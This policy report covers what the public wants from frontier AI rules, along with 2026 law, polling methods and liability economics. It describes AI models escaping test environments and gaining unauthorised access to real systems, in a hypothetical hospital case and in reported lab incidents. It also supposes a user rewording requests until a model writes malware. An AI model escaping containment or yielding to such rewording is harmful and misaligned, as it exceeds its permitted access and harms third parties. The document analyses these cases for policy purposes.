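# What the public wants from rules on frontier AI: liability, safety before speed, independent regulators and pauses

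## What are the four options, and where do they stand in law?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that firms build on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best-known developers. One such model can draft a contract, write software and look for weaknesses in a computer network, so it is awkward to regulate as a single-purpose product. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew this contrast with conventional tools in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Many of the newest systems are agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It has no agreed definition, and the wording can change what a survey question is about. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, described a proposed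 ban as covering programs that both surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down, which is a narrower category.

Surveys and legislatures keep returning to four ways of governing this technology, and each answers a different question.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and it comes in two main forms. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

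A safety priority means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, for instance when a test finds a fault a week before launch. A firm can adopt this priority on its own. Anthropic said in 2026 that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A government can impose the priority through mandatory safety standards, which are binding requirements on a model or its developer. Such standards often rely on pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before it becomes available.

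An independent regulator is a public body, separate from the industry and at some distance from ministers or the president, with legal powers over AI firms. Expertise without those powers is not enough. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the country's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. But the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, and firms are not obliged to hand over a model before release, disclose an incident, or act when the institute's assessment is worse than their own. For that reason, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insisted that the institute is not a regulator.

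A pause is a halt to developing AI above a stated level, either for a set time or until a condition is met. Proposals can differ widely in both the level and the end point. For example, one might stop the largest training runs for six months, while another might prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

### One model release under each option

A hypothetical firm has finished training a new agent and wants to release it on Monday, ahead of a rival. The agent broke out of its test environment in two of a hundred trial runs, and the engineers think a fix would take two months. The firm releases it anyway, and in the spring a customer's copy of the agent breaks into a hospital's booking system and shuts it down for three days.

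Liability rules apply only in the spring, when the hospital sues, so they don't prohibit Monday's launch. Under negligence, the hospital has to show that a careful firm would have waited, and the two failed trials are its best evidence. Under strict liability, it has to show only that the agent caused the damage. Either rule might still delay the launch, since a firm that expects to pay for the hospital's losses has a reason to take the two months for the fix. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hospital is to win and whether the firm could afford the damages.

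With a binding safety priority, the firm must fix the agent before launching it, and the rival may get to market first. The effect depends on what the standard requires. A limit of no escapes in a thousand runs would have stopped the launch, but a requirement to publish the test results would not have. Politicians can describe both as putting safety first.

With an independent regulator, the two-in-a-hundred figure would go to officials, who could rerun the trials, order a delay, approve the release, or attach conditions to it. Support for a strong regulator therefore doesn't show how cautious people want it to be.

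A pause applies earlier, at the training run. If the agent is above the stated level, the firm could not lawfully have built it during the pause. If it is below, Monday's launch goes ahead and the firm has to stop work only on a more powerful successor.

Governments can combine all four options. A regulator could set the standard for escapes, the courts could handle the hospital's claim, and a pause could hold until the regulator was operating. The proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would halt "advanced" development until a new federal body sets rules. The British committee also argued for combining approaches. It found ten gaps in the UK's framework, including missing safety evidence before release, no power to halt a deployment and inadequate liability, and concluded that no single approach would close them.

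### The law in December 2026

The United States had no federal statute specifically on liability for harm from frontier AI, so injured people relied mainly on state negligence and product liability law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defect, even if the manufacturer took care. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Claimants must still prove the defect, so the directive doesn't cover every harm an AI system causes. The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but whether it covers standalone software is unsettled.

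The EU again had the most binding rules on putting safety before speed. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. American federal law had no equivalent, and a White House agreement of 29 September 2026 left the matter to voluntary measures. California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. The UK had no statute on the safety of frontier AI.

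None of the three had a fully independent regulator. The closest was the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models, backed by fines. The AI Act scheduled enforcement to start in August 2026. But the office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so its powers are clearer than its independence. The US federal government had no such body. In Britain, ministers were seeking some new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out plans to examine how firms should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers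 over foreign AI firms* (2026), Elle Smith read the new clause as giving government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The House of Commons was still considering changes from the Lords on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

None of the three jurisdictions, the EU, the UK and the US, had a law that paused frontier development. The European Commission can have a particular model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but that power does not halt the rest of the industry. British ministers had no dedicated power to stop the deployment of even a dangerous model. In the United States, a pause existed only as a proposal.

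Neither Britain nor the United States looked close to passing a comprehensive AI law. The British government wanted international agreement first and planned to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common standards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a more practical reason: a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported on 7 December in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. That worry has some force because firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In late October,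 Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that the states had written their own laws and that the White House wanted to stop them.

### Two meanings of "AI moratorium"

Because of that dispute between Washington and the states, "AI moratorium" has two opposite meanings in American politics. It can mean a halt to AI development, which is the same as a pause and restrains firms. It can also mean a halt to state AI laws, which frees firms from rules that states have made or might make. The legal term for the second meaning is preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

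The second usage became common in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. A three-year version returned on 4 June 2026 in a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explained that the freeze would apply to state laws on the development of AI. In exchange, the leading laboratories would undergo audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the package within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections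 for Three Years* (2026).

A survey respondent could easily confuse "a three-year moratorium on state AI development laws" with "a three-year moratorium on AI development." The phrases differ by two words, but a person who wants tight control of AI would probably oppose the first and support the second. A poll figure for or against "a moratorium" therefore can't be interpreted without the full question.

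### The events around the 2026 polls

Several of the most recent American polls date from September and October 2026, when AI safety was in the news almost daily. The news began in mid-July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Anthropic first disclosed similar incidents involving its own models on 30 July, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Both companies' models had left their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

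Warnings from laboratory staff followed. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune. Some colleagues who stayed in their jobs publicly agreed with him. In remarks collected by Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

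Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to InternetUA's *Гра з життями людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report dated 16 September. Bilal Chughtai had left Google DeepMind, warning that time to prevent a catastrophe was running short, also according to that report. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "pacing the frontier", according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. Two days later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported the departure of David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and wanted AI laboratories to run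 like nuclear plants.

The polls came at different points in this sequence. The firm Data for Progress released a survey of likely voters on 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, so it probably conducted most of the interviews before he posted. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, after the resignations and Amodei's essay but before President Trump announced the White House agreement on 29 September, according to the dates in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published their poll on 8 October. By then laboratory leaders were asking for a slowdown and Trump was resisting one, arguing that China would gain, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

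It is hard to tell how far the news moved opinion. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether people would oppose a new data centre in their community, and opposition had grown from 65% to 72%. But electricity prices had also surged, and opposition to data centres is at best weak evidence of views on liability or a pause.

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Before the vote, a report in Claims Journal called AI a key issue, largely because of data centres and fears for jobs. But Athena Smith (2026) wrote afterwards, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, that AI had rarely been the headline issue on the campaign trail. She expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of control, though she thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible.

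## How do researchers measure what people want from AI rules?

Pollsters estimate the opinions of millions of people by questioning a thousand or two. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gave a figure for all American adults based on 2,140 interviews by the Associated Press and NORC. The reliability of such a figure depends on how the pollsters found those people and what they asked them.

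### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. A pollster might draw addresses at random from the postal service's list and write to those households. Because the addresses are random, the sample should include AI enthusiasts and people who have never used a chatbot in roughly their true proportions.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, often through an online advertisement or a rewards site. Nobody knows what chance each person had of joining. Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for a difference the pollster hasn't measured. If the volunteers are keener on technology than other people of the same age and education, the weighted sample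 will still be keener on technology than the population.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared 28 survey results with official data. In 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to nearly 30,000 American adults from three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

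Much of the error in opt-in polls seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents trap questions about things almost nobody has done. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four trap questions. Before screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions. Removing the people who failed a trap question cut that to 1%, though Mercer found no method that reliably catches every bogus respondent.

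Pollsters disagree about whether only probability samples are credible. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) argue in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble* that they are, partly because AI agents can now fill in opt-in surveys and pass nearly all the attention checks. Both work for NORC, which runs a probability panel. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for Verasight, which conducts both kinds of survey, point out in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that only about two or three in every hundred people invited to a rigorous probability survey now take it. Those few may be unusual too. Enns ran an expensive probability survey shortly before the 2020 presidential election, and it overstated Joe Biden's lead by more than 16 points.

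Enns and Marshall also object that Pew tested mediocre opt-in samples, two of which drew on marketplaces that pool respondents from many panels. This is a fair defence of better opt-in surveys, but not of polls that used a marketplace. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed likely American voters through one such marketplace, Cint Exchange. The institute had YouGov, a larger polling firm, repeat some of its questions in 2023, and reported similar results. The match makes a fault specific to one panel less likely, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so it can't rule out a fault that opt-in panels share.

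A probability sample is still better for estimating an exact percentage, particularly among young people. The choice matters less when one side leads by a wide margin, because an error of six points could easily reverse a lead of 51% to 45% but not one of 78% to 8%.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will usually miss the true figure by a little, just as a hundred tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly fifty heads. The margin of error measures this chance variation:

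margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the sample size. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so if a pollster drew many random samples, about 95% of them would give a result within the margin of the true figure. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest.

Weighting increases the margin of error. Suppose a pollster counts 500 respondents as one and a half people each and another 500 as half a person each. The total is still 1,000, but the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A common shortcut for finding the effective sample size, which the polling firm Change Research (2025) uses, is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 800. The design effect is the actual sample size divided by the effective one, or 1.25 in this example,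 and the margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

The AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 people is about as precise as a simple random sample of about 540. The poll reported a margin of error of ±4.2 points, which is about 1.36 times the 3.1 points that the simple formula gives with p = 0.5 and n = 1,007. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 1.85, and dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives the effective sample size of about 540.

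That loss is fairly ordinary. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey of 1,320 American adults, reported a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of ±3.48 points. The Associated Press and NORC poll's margin of ±2.9 points implies a design effect of about 1.9.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The AI Policy Institute's sample included about 339 Republicans, and if the same design effect applies to them, the margin for that group is roughly ±7 points. The institute reported that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. A five-point gap between groups of that size could easily be due to chance.

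These calculations assume that respondents were selected at random, but respondents to an opt-in poll volunteer. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quotes the association's own view that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". The association's code lets pollsters give a measure of precision for such samples only if they explain the statistical model behind it. The ±4.2 points are therefore best read as a minimum, because they cover chance variation but not the error that arises if the volunteers differ from other voters.

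### Five ways to ask

A single-proposal question describes one policy and asks whether the respondent supports or opposes it. For example, a question in the June poll, reproduced word for word in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), described a formal safety review for advanced models, then gave the supporters' case and the opponents' warning of red tape and slower innovation. This format can show whether people find a policy acceptable, but not how much they care about it or whether they would prefer something else. The same person can support strict liability, a regulator and a pause in consecutive answers, even if a legislature has time for only one.

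Agree-or-disagree questions present a statement instead. They are quick, and repeating the same statement each year can reveal a trend. But respondents normally hear only one side, and a carelessly worded statement may contain two claims. One statement in the June poll combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful with the claim that Congress should ensure someone addresses that risk. A voter who fears losing control but distrusts Congress has no good answer.

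In a forced choice, respondents must pick between two or more stated policies, usually with a "not sure" option. This is a harder test because choosing one policy means giving up another, but the result applies only to the options offered. In the June poll, a temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%, so neither result alone measures support for a ban.

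The institute's losing option, "no regulation", also placed all responsibility for illegal activity on the users of AI. Someone who disliked new safety rules but wanted developers to be held liable in court would have had trouble choosing it. The opposing option, mandatory standards, mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control but did not mention any cost of the standards.

A question with several options can include a compromise, but support for the compromise may be hard to interpret. The institute offered three positions on state AI laws: 20% would let states set their own rules, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, and 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes a law. The institute added the 20% and the 50% and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. It could have added the 16% and the 50% and reported, just as correctly, that 66% wanted states to stop regulating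 AI either immediately or once Congress passes a law. A follow-up question about second choices would help to separate the two readings.

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between packages of AI rules whose features vary at random. One package might combine an independent regulator with large fines and a six-month delay to new models, and the other might have no regulator, small fines and no delay. Over thousands of choices, researchers can compare how often people pick packages with and without a regulator. Because the other features are random, the difference measures how much a regulator affects people's choices.

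Conjoint experiments reveal trade-offs well and make it harder for respondents to guess which answer the researchers want. They do not measure majority support, because a minority that always chooses based on one feature can give that feature a large average effect even if most people lean mildly the other way. The results also depend on the range of options tested for each feature. For example, a ten-year delay may affect choices much more than a six-month one.

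### Agreement and made-up opinions

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. YouGov measured it by randomly assigning British respondents different questions about the war in Ukraine. Of those asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukrainians, 24% agreed. Of those asked whether it was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, only 17% chose "too little".

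The size of acquiescence bias depends on the survey panel. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) gave people either a political claim or its opposite, such as a statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. Without acquiescence, both versions should give the same estimate of how many people believe the claim. On the survey platform Lucid, the estimates differed by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 on a better panel. Attention checks reduced the bias on Lucid but did not remove it.

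This applies to the AI Policy Institute's poll, which used Cint and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Its best-known result is that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed off switch. Acquiescence may differ between claims about political news and policy proposals, so the 86% can't be corrected exactly. But subtracting the full 12 points would still leave 74% in agreement. Acquiescence therefore casts doubt on the exact figure but gives little reason to think that most voters oppose an off switch.

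A related difficulty is the non-attitude, an answer someone makes up on the spot because a pollster asked. In the classic demonstration, political scientist George Bishop asked Americans whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents gave an opinion anyway, according to University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). In one version of the experiment, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion from 24% to 4%, HuffPost reported.

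*Fictitious issues revisited* found that Britons who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on policies that did not exist. The same problem can arise with real laws. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott ran experiments on the USA Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, and warned that pollsters could end up "manufacturing, rather than measuring" opinion when the public knows little about an issue.

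General attitudes to AI look fairly real, rather than invented on the spot to answer a survey. The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. If people had invented their answers each time, the correlation between the two sets would be near 0, while perfect consistency would give 1. The correlation was 0.64 for the effect people expected AI to have on the United States and 0.55 for their views on local data centres. For comparison, it was 0.66 for how often they used AI, which is a behaviour rather than an opinion.

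People may have weaker opinions about particular institutions than about regulation in general. In the spring interviews, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Someone can firmly want more regulation without having a view on strict liability or a regulator's legal status. Questions about detailed proposals therefore need an easy way to answer "not sure", and perhaps some explanation first. Providing that explanation is one reason to hold deliberative exercises.

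### The sponsor's choices and a checklist

A poll's sponsor can change the result substantially through question wording, without falsifying anything. YouGov showed this with the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that few Britons follow closely. In response to a neutral question, 20% wanted the UK to leave it. When YouGov asked another random group whether they agreed that the UK should leave so that it could better control its borders, 38% agreed. The second question gave a reason to leave but none to stay. Most people know as little about AI licensing as they do about that treaty, so similar wording could have a similar effect.

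Sponsors also choose which result to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute headlined the 86% support for an off switch, which came from a one-sided statement that didn't mention drawbacks or explain how the switch would work. When its question about government safety testing included critics' arguments, 59% were in favor. The policies differ, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the first number would think support for regulation was stronger than the two results together suggest. To its credit, the institute published the full questions, so anyone can compare them.

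Five questions will catch most of the problems in an AI poll:

- Who paid for it? A sponsor with a cause can run a fair poll, but it should publish every question and answer, including the unflattering ones.
- Who answered? Look for the country, the method of recruitment, and whether the sample covers all adults or only likely voters.
- What alternative did the question offer? Support for a pause over no rules at all is compatible with a strong preference for something milder.
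- Did the question name a cost? "Red tape" is vague, while a year's delay to a useful medical tool gives people something definite to weigh.
- How many were unsure? If the AI Policy Institute had dropped the 19% who were unsure about a ban or no regulation, its 63% for a ban would have become 79%.

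## Does the public want AI firms held liable, and what would that demand?

Large majorities of Americans say AI companies should pay when their products do harm, but pollsters rarely ask about it. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects findings from about two dozen surveys, none of them about compensating people injured by an AI system. Most of the few polls on that subject come from groups that campaign for tighter rules, and because the polls are American, they are a poor guide to opinion in other countries.

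### What the polls asked

The broadest question comes from a 2025 poll of American voters, described in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*. When people follow a chatbot's advice and come to harm, 79% of respondents thought the company "definitely" or "probably" should be legally liable. Respondents also wanted chatbots to meet the legal standards of licensed professionals when giving medical advice (75%) or financial advice (73%). Answers were similar among Trump and Harris voters, and across income and education levels.

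These answers aren't fully consistent. A financial adviser who recommends a sensible fund isn't liable when the market falls, because liability depends only on whether the advice was competent. In the question about harmful advice, a bad outcome seems to be enough for liability. If everyone answered both questions, at least 54% of voters endorsed both the outcome test and the professional standard for medical advice. They clearly want companies held liable for bad advice, but the poll can't show whether they think a company that took proper care should still pay.

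Support was lower when the alternative was legal protection for companies. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports a Bullfinch Group poll of 2,000 adults, conducted online from 6 to 11 September 2025. Respondents could say that people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold developers or deployers (businesses that offer someone else's model to their own customers) liable for damages. Or they could say that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Respondents favored the right to damages by 59% to 20%, with 21% unsure. The 1,700 registered voters among them favored it by 62% to 20%.

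That wording was unfavorable to the companies. Few people would want to protect a firm that had helped to build a chemical weapon, and the question gave no argument for protection, such as cheaper or better products. The published questionnaire also lists a question about AI-made weapons and blackmail before the one on liability, so respondents may have had those dangers in mind. The advocacy group Demand Progress used the results to attack a bill from Senator Ted Cruz in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025). Even with this wording, only about six in ten chose damages. Many people probably hadn't thought about the matter and so said they were unsure.

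In a YouGov survey of 2,000 voting-age Americans that same month, 90% agreed that families should be able to sue if a company's AI had contributed to a child's suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. Just as many agreed that the law should make these companies put their users' interests first, as doctors and lawyers must do for patients and clients. Respondents could choose between two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, and only two people volunteered "no opinion" on the right to sue. This format encourages agreement, and the question about lawsuits named harms that attract strong sympathy. Still, correcting for any plausible tendency to agree would leave a majority in favor.

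In an earlier, undated poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 73% of voters similarly wanted AI companies to be liable for harm from technology they create, according to *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. AIPI then polled Californians about SB 1047, a 2024 state bill that combined safety tests for advanced models with liability for catastrophic harm. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* reports that they supported the bill as written by 65% to 25%, with 57% of Republicans in favour. Because the bill combined the two measures, some supporters may have cared about the tests and hardly at all about liability.

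### From chatbots to catastrophes

Most of these questions concern a person who talks to a chatbot and gets hurt. The worst harms from frontier development would instead fall on people who never used the product, and the damages could far exceed any company's assets.

The best evidence on such cases comes from *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in six mostly Republican states. Nationally, 70% wanted a heavy penalty if an AI system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Fewer wanted one for a major error in a legal case (58%) or incorrect study help (43%).

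Respondents therefore distinguished between serious and trivial harm, which suggests that they didn't want to punish AI companies for just anything. They were as severe about attacks on strangers as about harm to a user. But Toscano and Stone counted support for "major financial fines or penalties", which isn't quite liability in the ordinary sense, because a fine normally goes to the government rather than to the victim, as damages would. Someone could want to punish the company in the power-plant case without having a view on who should compensate the hospitals and shops that lost electricity.

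Two other polls from 2026 also suggest that the public wants AI firms held liable, but neither is strong evidence. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told *Wired* that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, as quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). He didn't give the question's wording or the sample size. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, only 8% chose "no regulation", with users responsible for any illegal activity, over mandatory standards. That question combined liability with regulation, so it didn't test views on liability alone.

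At least 82% of Massachusetts voters thought that AI systems without safeguards could create serious risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). But a voter who fears such an attack might prefer to prevent it and see lawsuits as too late. None of these polls asked people to choose between negligence and strict liability, or whether firms should have to carry insurance, although these rules determine how much a right to sue is worth.

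### One crime under three kinds of liability

Suppose a man who can't program wants to extort money from a chain of pharmacies. He tells a frontier model that he is testing the chain's security and asks it for malware. The model refuses. He keeps rewording the request, and on the sixth attempt he gets a working program, which switches off the refrigerators in 300 shops overnight and ruins $40 million of insulin and vaccines. The police catch him, but he has no money, so the chain sues the developer. Before release, the developer's own testers had found that rewording a request often got past the model's refusals. A filter costing $3 million a year would have caught the reworded request.

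Under negligence, the chain has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The developer must have owed the pharmacies reasonable care, although they had never dealt with each other. American courts don't usually make one party protect a stranger from somebody else's crime, but they are more willing to when the defendant's own conduct increased the danger.
- **Breach.** The developer must have fallen short of reasonable care. The test results are the chain's best evidence here, because they show that the developer knew about the weakness and released the model anyway.
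- **Causation.** The attack must have depended on the model. If the man could have copied the same program from a hackers' forum, the claim is weak. The developer will also argue that a deliberate crime breaks the link between its carelessness and the loss. The chain can reply that this was precisely the kind of crime the filter was for.
- **Damage.** Spoiled medicine is damage to property, so it counts. If the attack had only stopped the tills for a day, many American courts would refuse to compensate the lost sales, which they class as purely economic loss. Many cyberattacks cause mainly that kind of loss.

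Product liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. The pharmacy chain would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product, which is easier for a packaged app than for something that resembles a service. It would then have to show a defect. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost, and the filter is an obvious candidate. This test is close to the one for breach, so product liability is often less strict than its reputation suggests. The European Union's new directive is stricter, but only individuals can claim under it, so a patient injured by spoiled insulin could sue but the chain could not recover its $40 million.

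Under full strict liability, the chain would need to prove only causation and damage. The developer would pay even if it had installed the filter and the man had found a way round it. American courts have traditionally kept this rule for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and software development isn't established as one of them. Strict liability also gives a firm a reason to ask whether to release the model in the first place, which negligence largely doesn't. A careful firm pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, however many customers it signs up, but under strict liability it pays for all of them.

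### How much care is reasonable?

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A precaution is due if its cost is below the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the loss. If an attack like the one on the pharmacies has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cause a $40 million loss, the expected loss (P × L) is $4 million a year. A filter that prevents it costs $3 million (B), less than the expected loss, so leaving it out is careless.

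The answer changes if the filter stops only half of such attacks. It then saves an expected $2 million at a cost of $3 million, and the developer can reasonably do without it. The answer also changes if the filter blocks honest security researchers and costs them $1.5 million of work, because B rises to $4.5 million, above the expected loss of $4 million. But one filter protects everybody, so if ten similar chains face the same danger, the expected loss is $40 million and the filter is well worth its cost.

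Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and they would struggle to do it for frontier AI because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The rule is most useful for ordinary, repeated failures, where a developer has data, and for rare catastrophes it mostly helps identify what the two sides would dispute.

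### When the firm cannot pay

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the danger. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $200 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. The remaining $800 million of expected harm falls on victims or taxpayers.

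Moving from negligence to strict liability doesn't solve this, because the firm goes bankrupt under either rule. Compensation depends on how much money is available to cover claims.

| Arrangement | Most that victims can collect | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm could pay in full | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Firm has $20 billion and no insurance | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Same firm must also carry $30 billion of insurance | $50 billion | $500 million |
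| Law caps damages at $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |

In the insured case, the firm expects to lose $200 million of its own and pays a premium of about $300 million, assuming the insurer prices the risk correctly and adds nothing for its own costs. The pricing is useful because an insurer with $30 billion at stake has a strong reason to inspect the model and to charge less if the developer fixes it. But insurers price risks from past losses, and there are none for a disaster of this kind. They may refuse to sell the cover or exclude catastrophes from it, in which case compulsory insurance would work like a ban.

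Liability caps make insurance easier to buy, but they weaken the incentive to prevent harm. The American nuclear industry has had a cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any damages beyond that. Supporters consider this arrangement necessary for having a nuclear industry, while critics consider it a subsidy.

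Penalties could work if they applied to smaller accidents that don't bankrupt the firm. Suppose the weakness behind the $100 billion disaster also has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, which the firm can afford. If a court would add $8 billion in punitive damages in that smaller case, the firm would expect to pay an extra $800 million, the same amount that insolvency had removed from its expected liability. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, though, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Legislatures can also set fines for skipping a test or hiding an incident, even if no accident occurs. The voters who told Toscano and Stone that they wanted major penalties may have had something like this in mind, though the survey didn't cover it.

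### What firms would have to do

A developer that expected lawsuits would have to keep good records. In the pharmacy case, it would need to know which version of the model the man used, what he asked, which tests that version had passed, and who approved the release. Keeping some of these records conflicts with privacy, because the most useful evidence is often a customer's conversation. A firm that deletes conversations after 30 days can't reconstruct an attack from last year.

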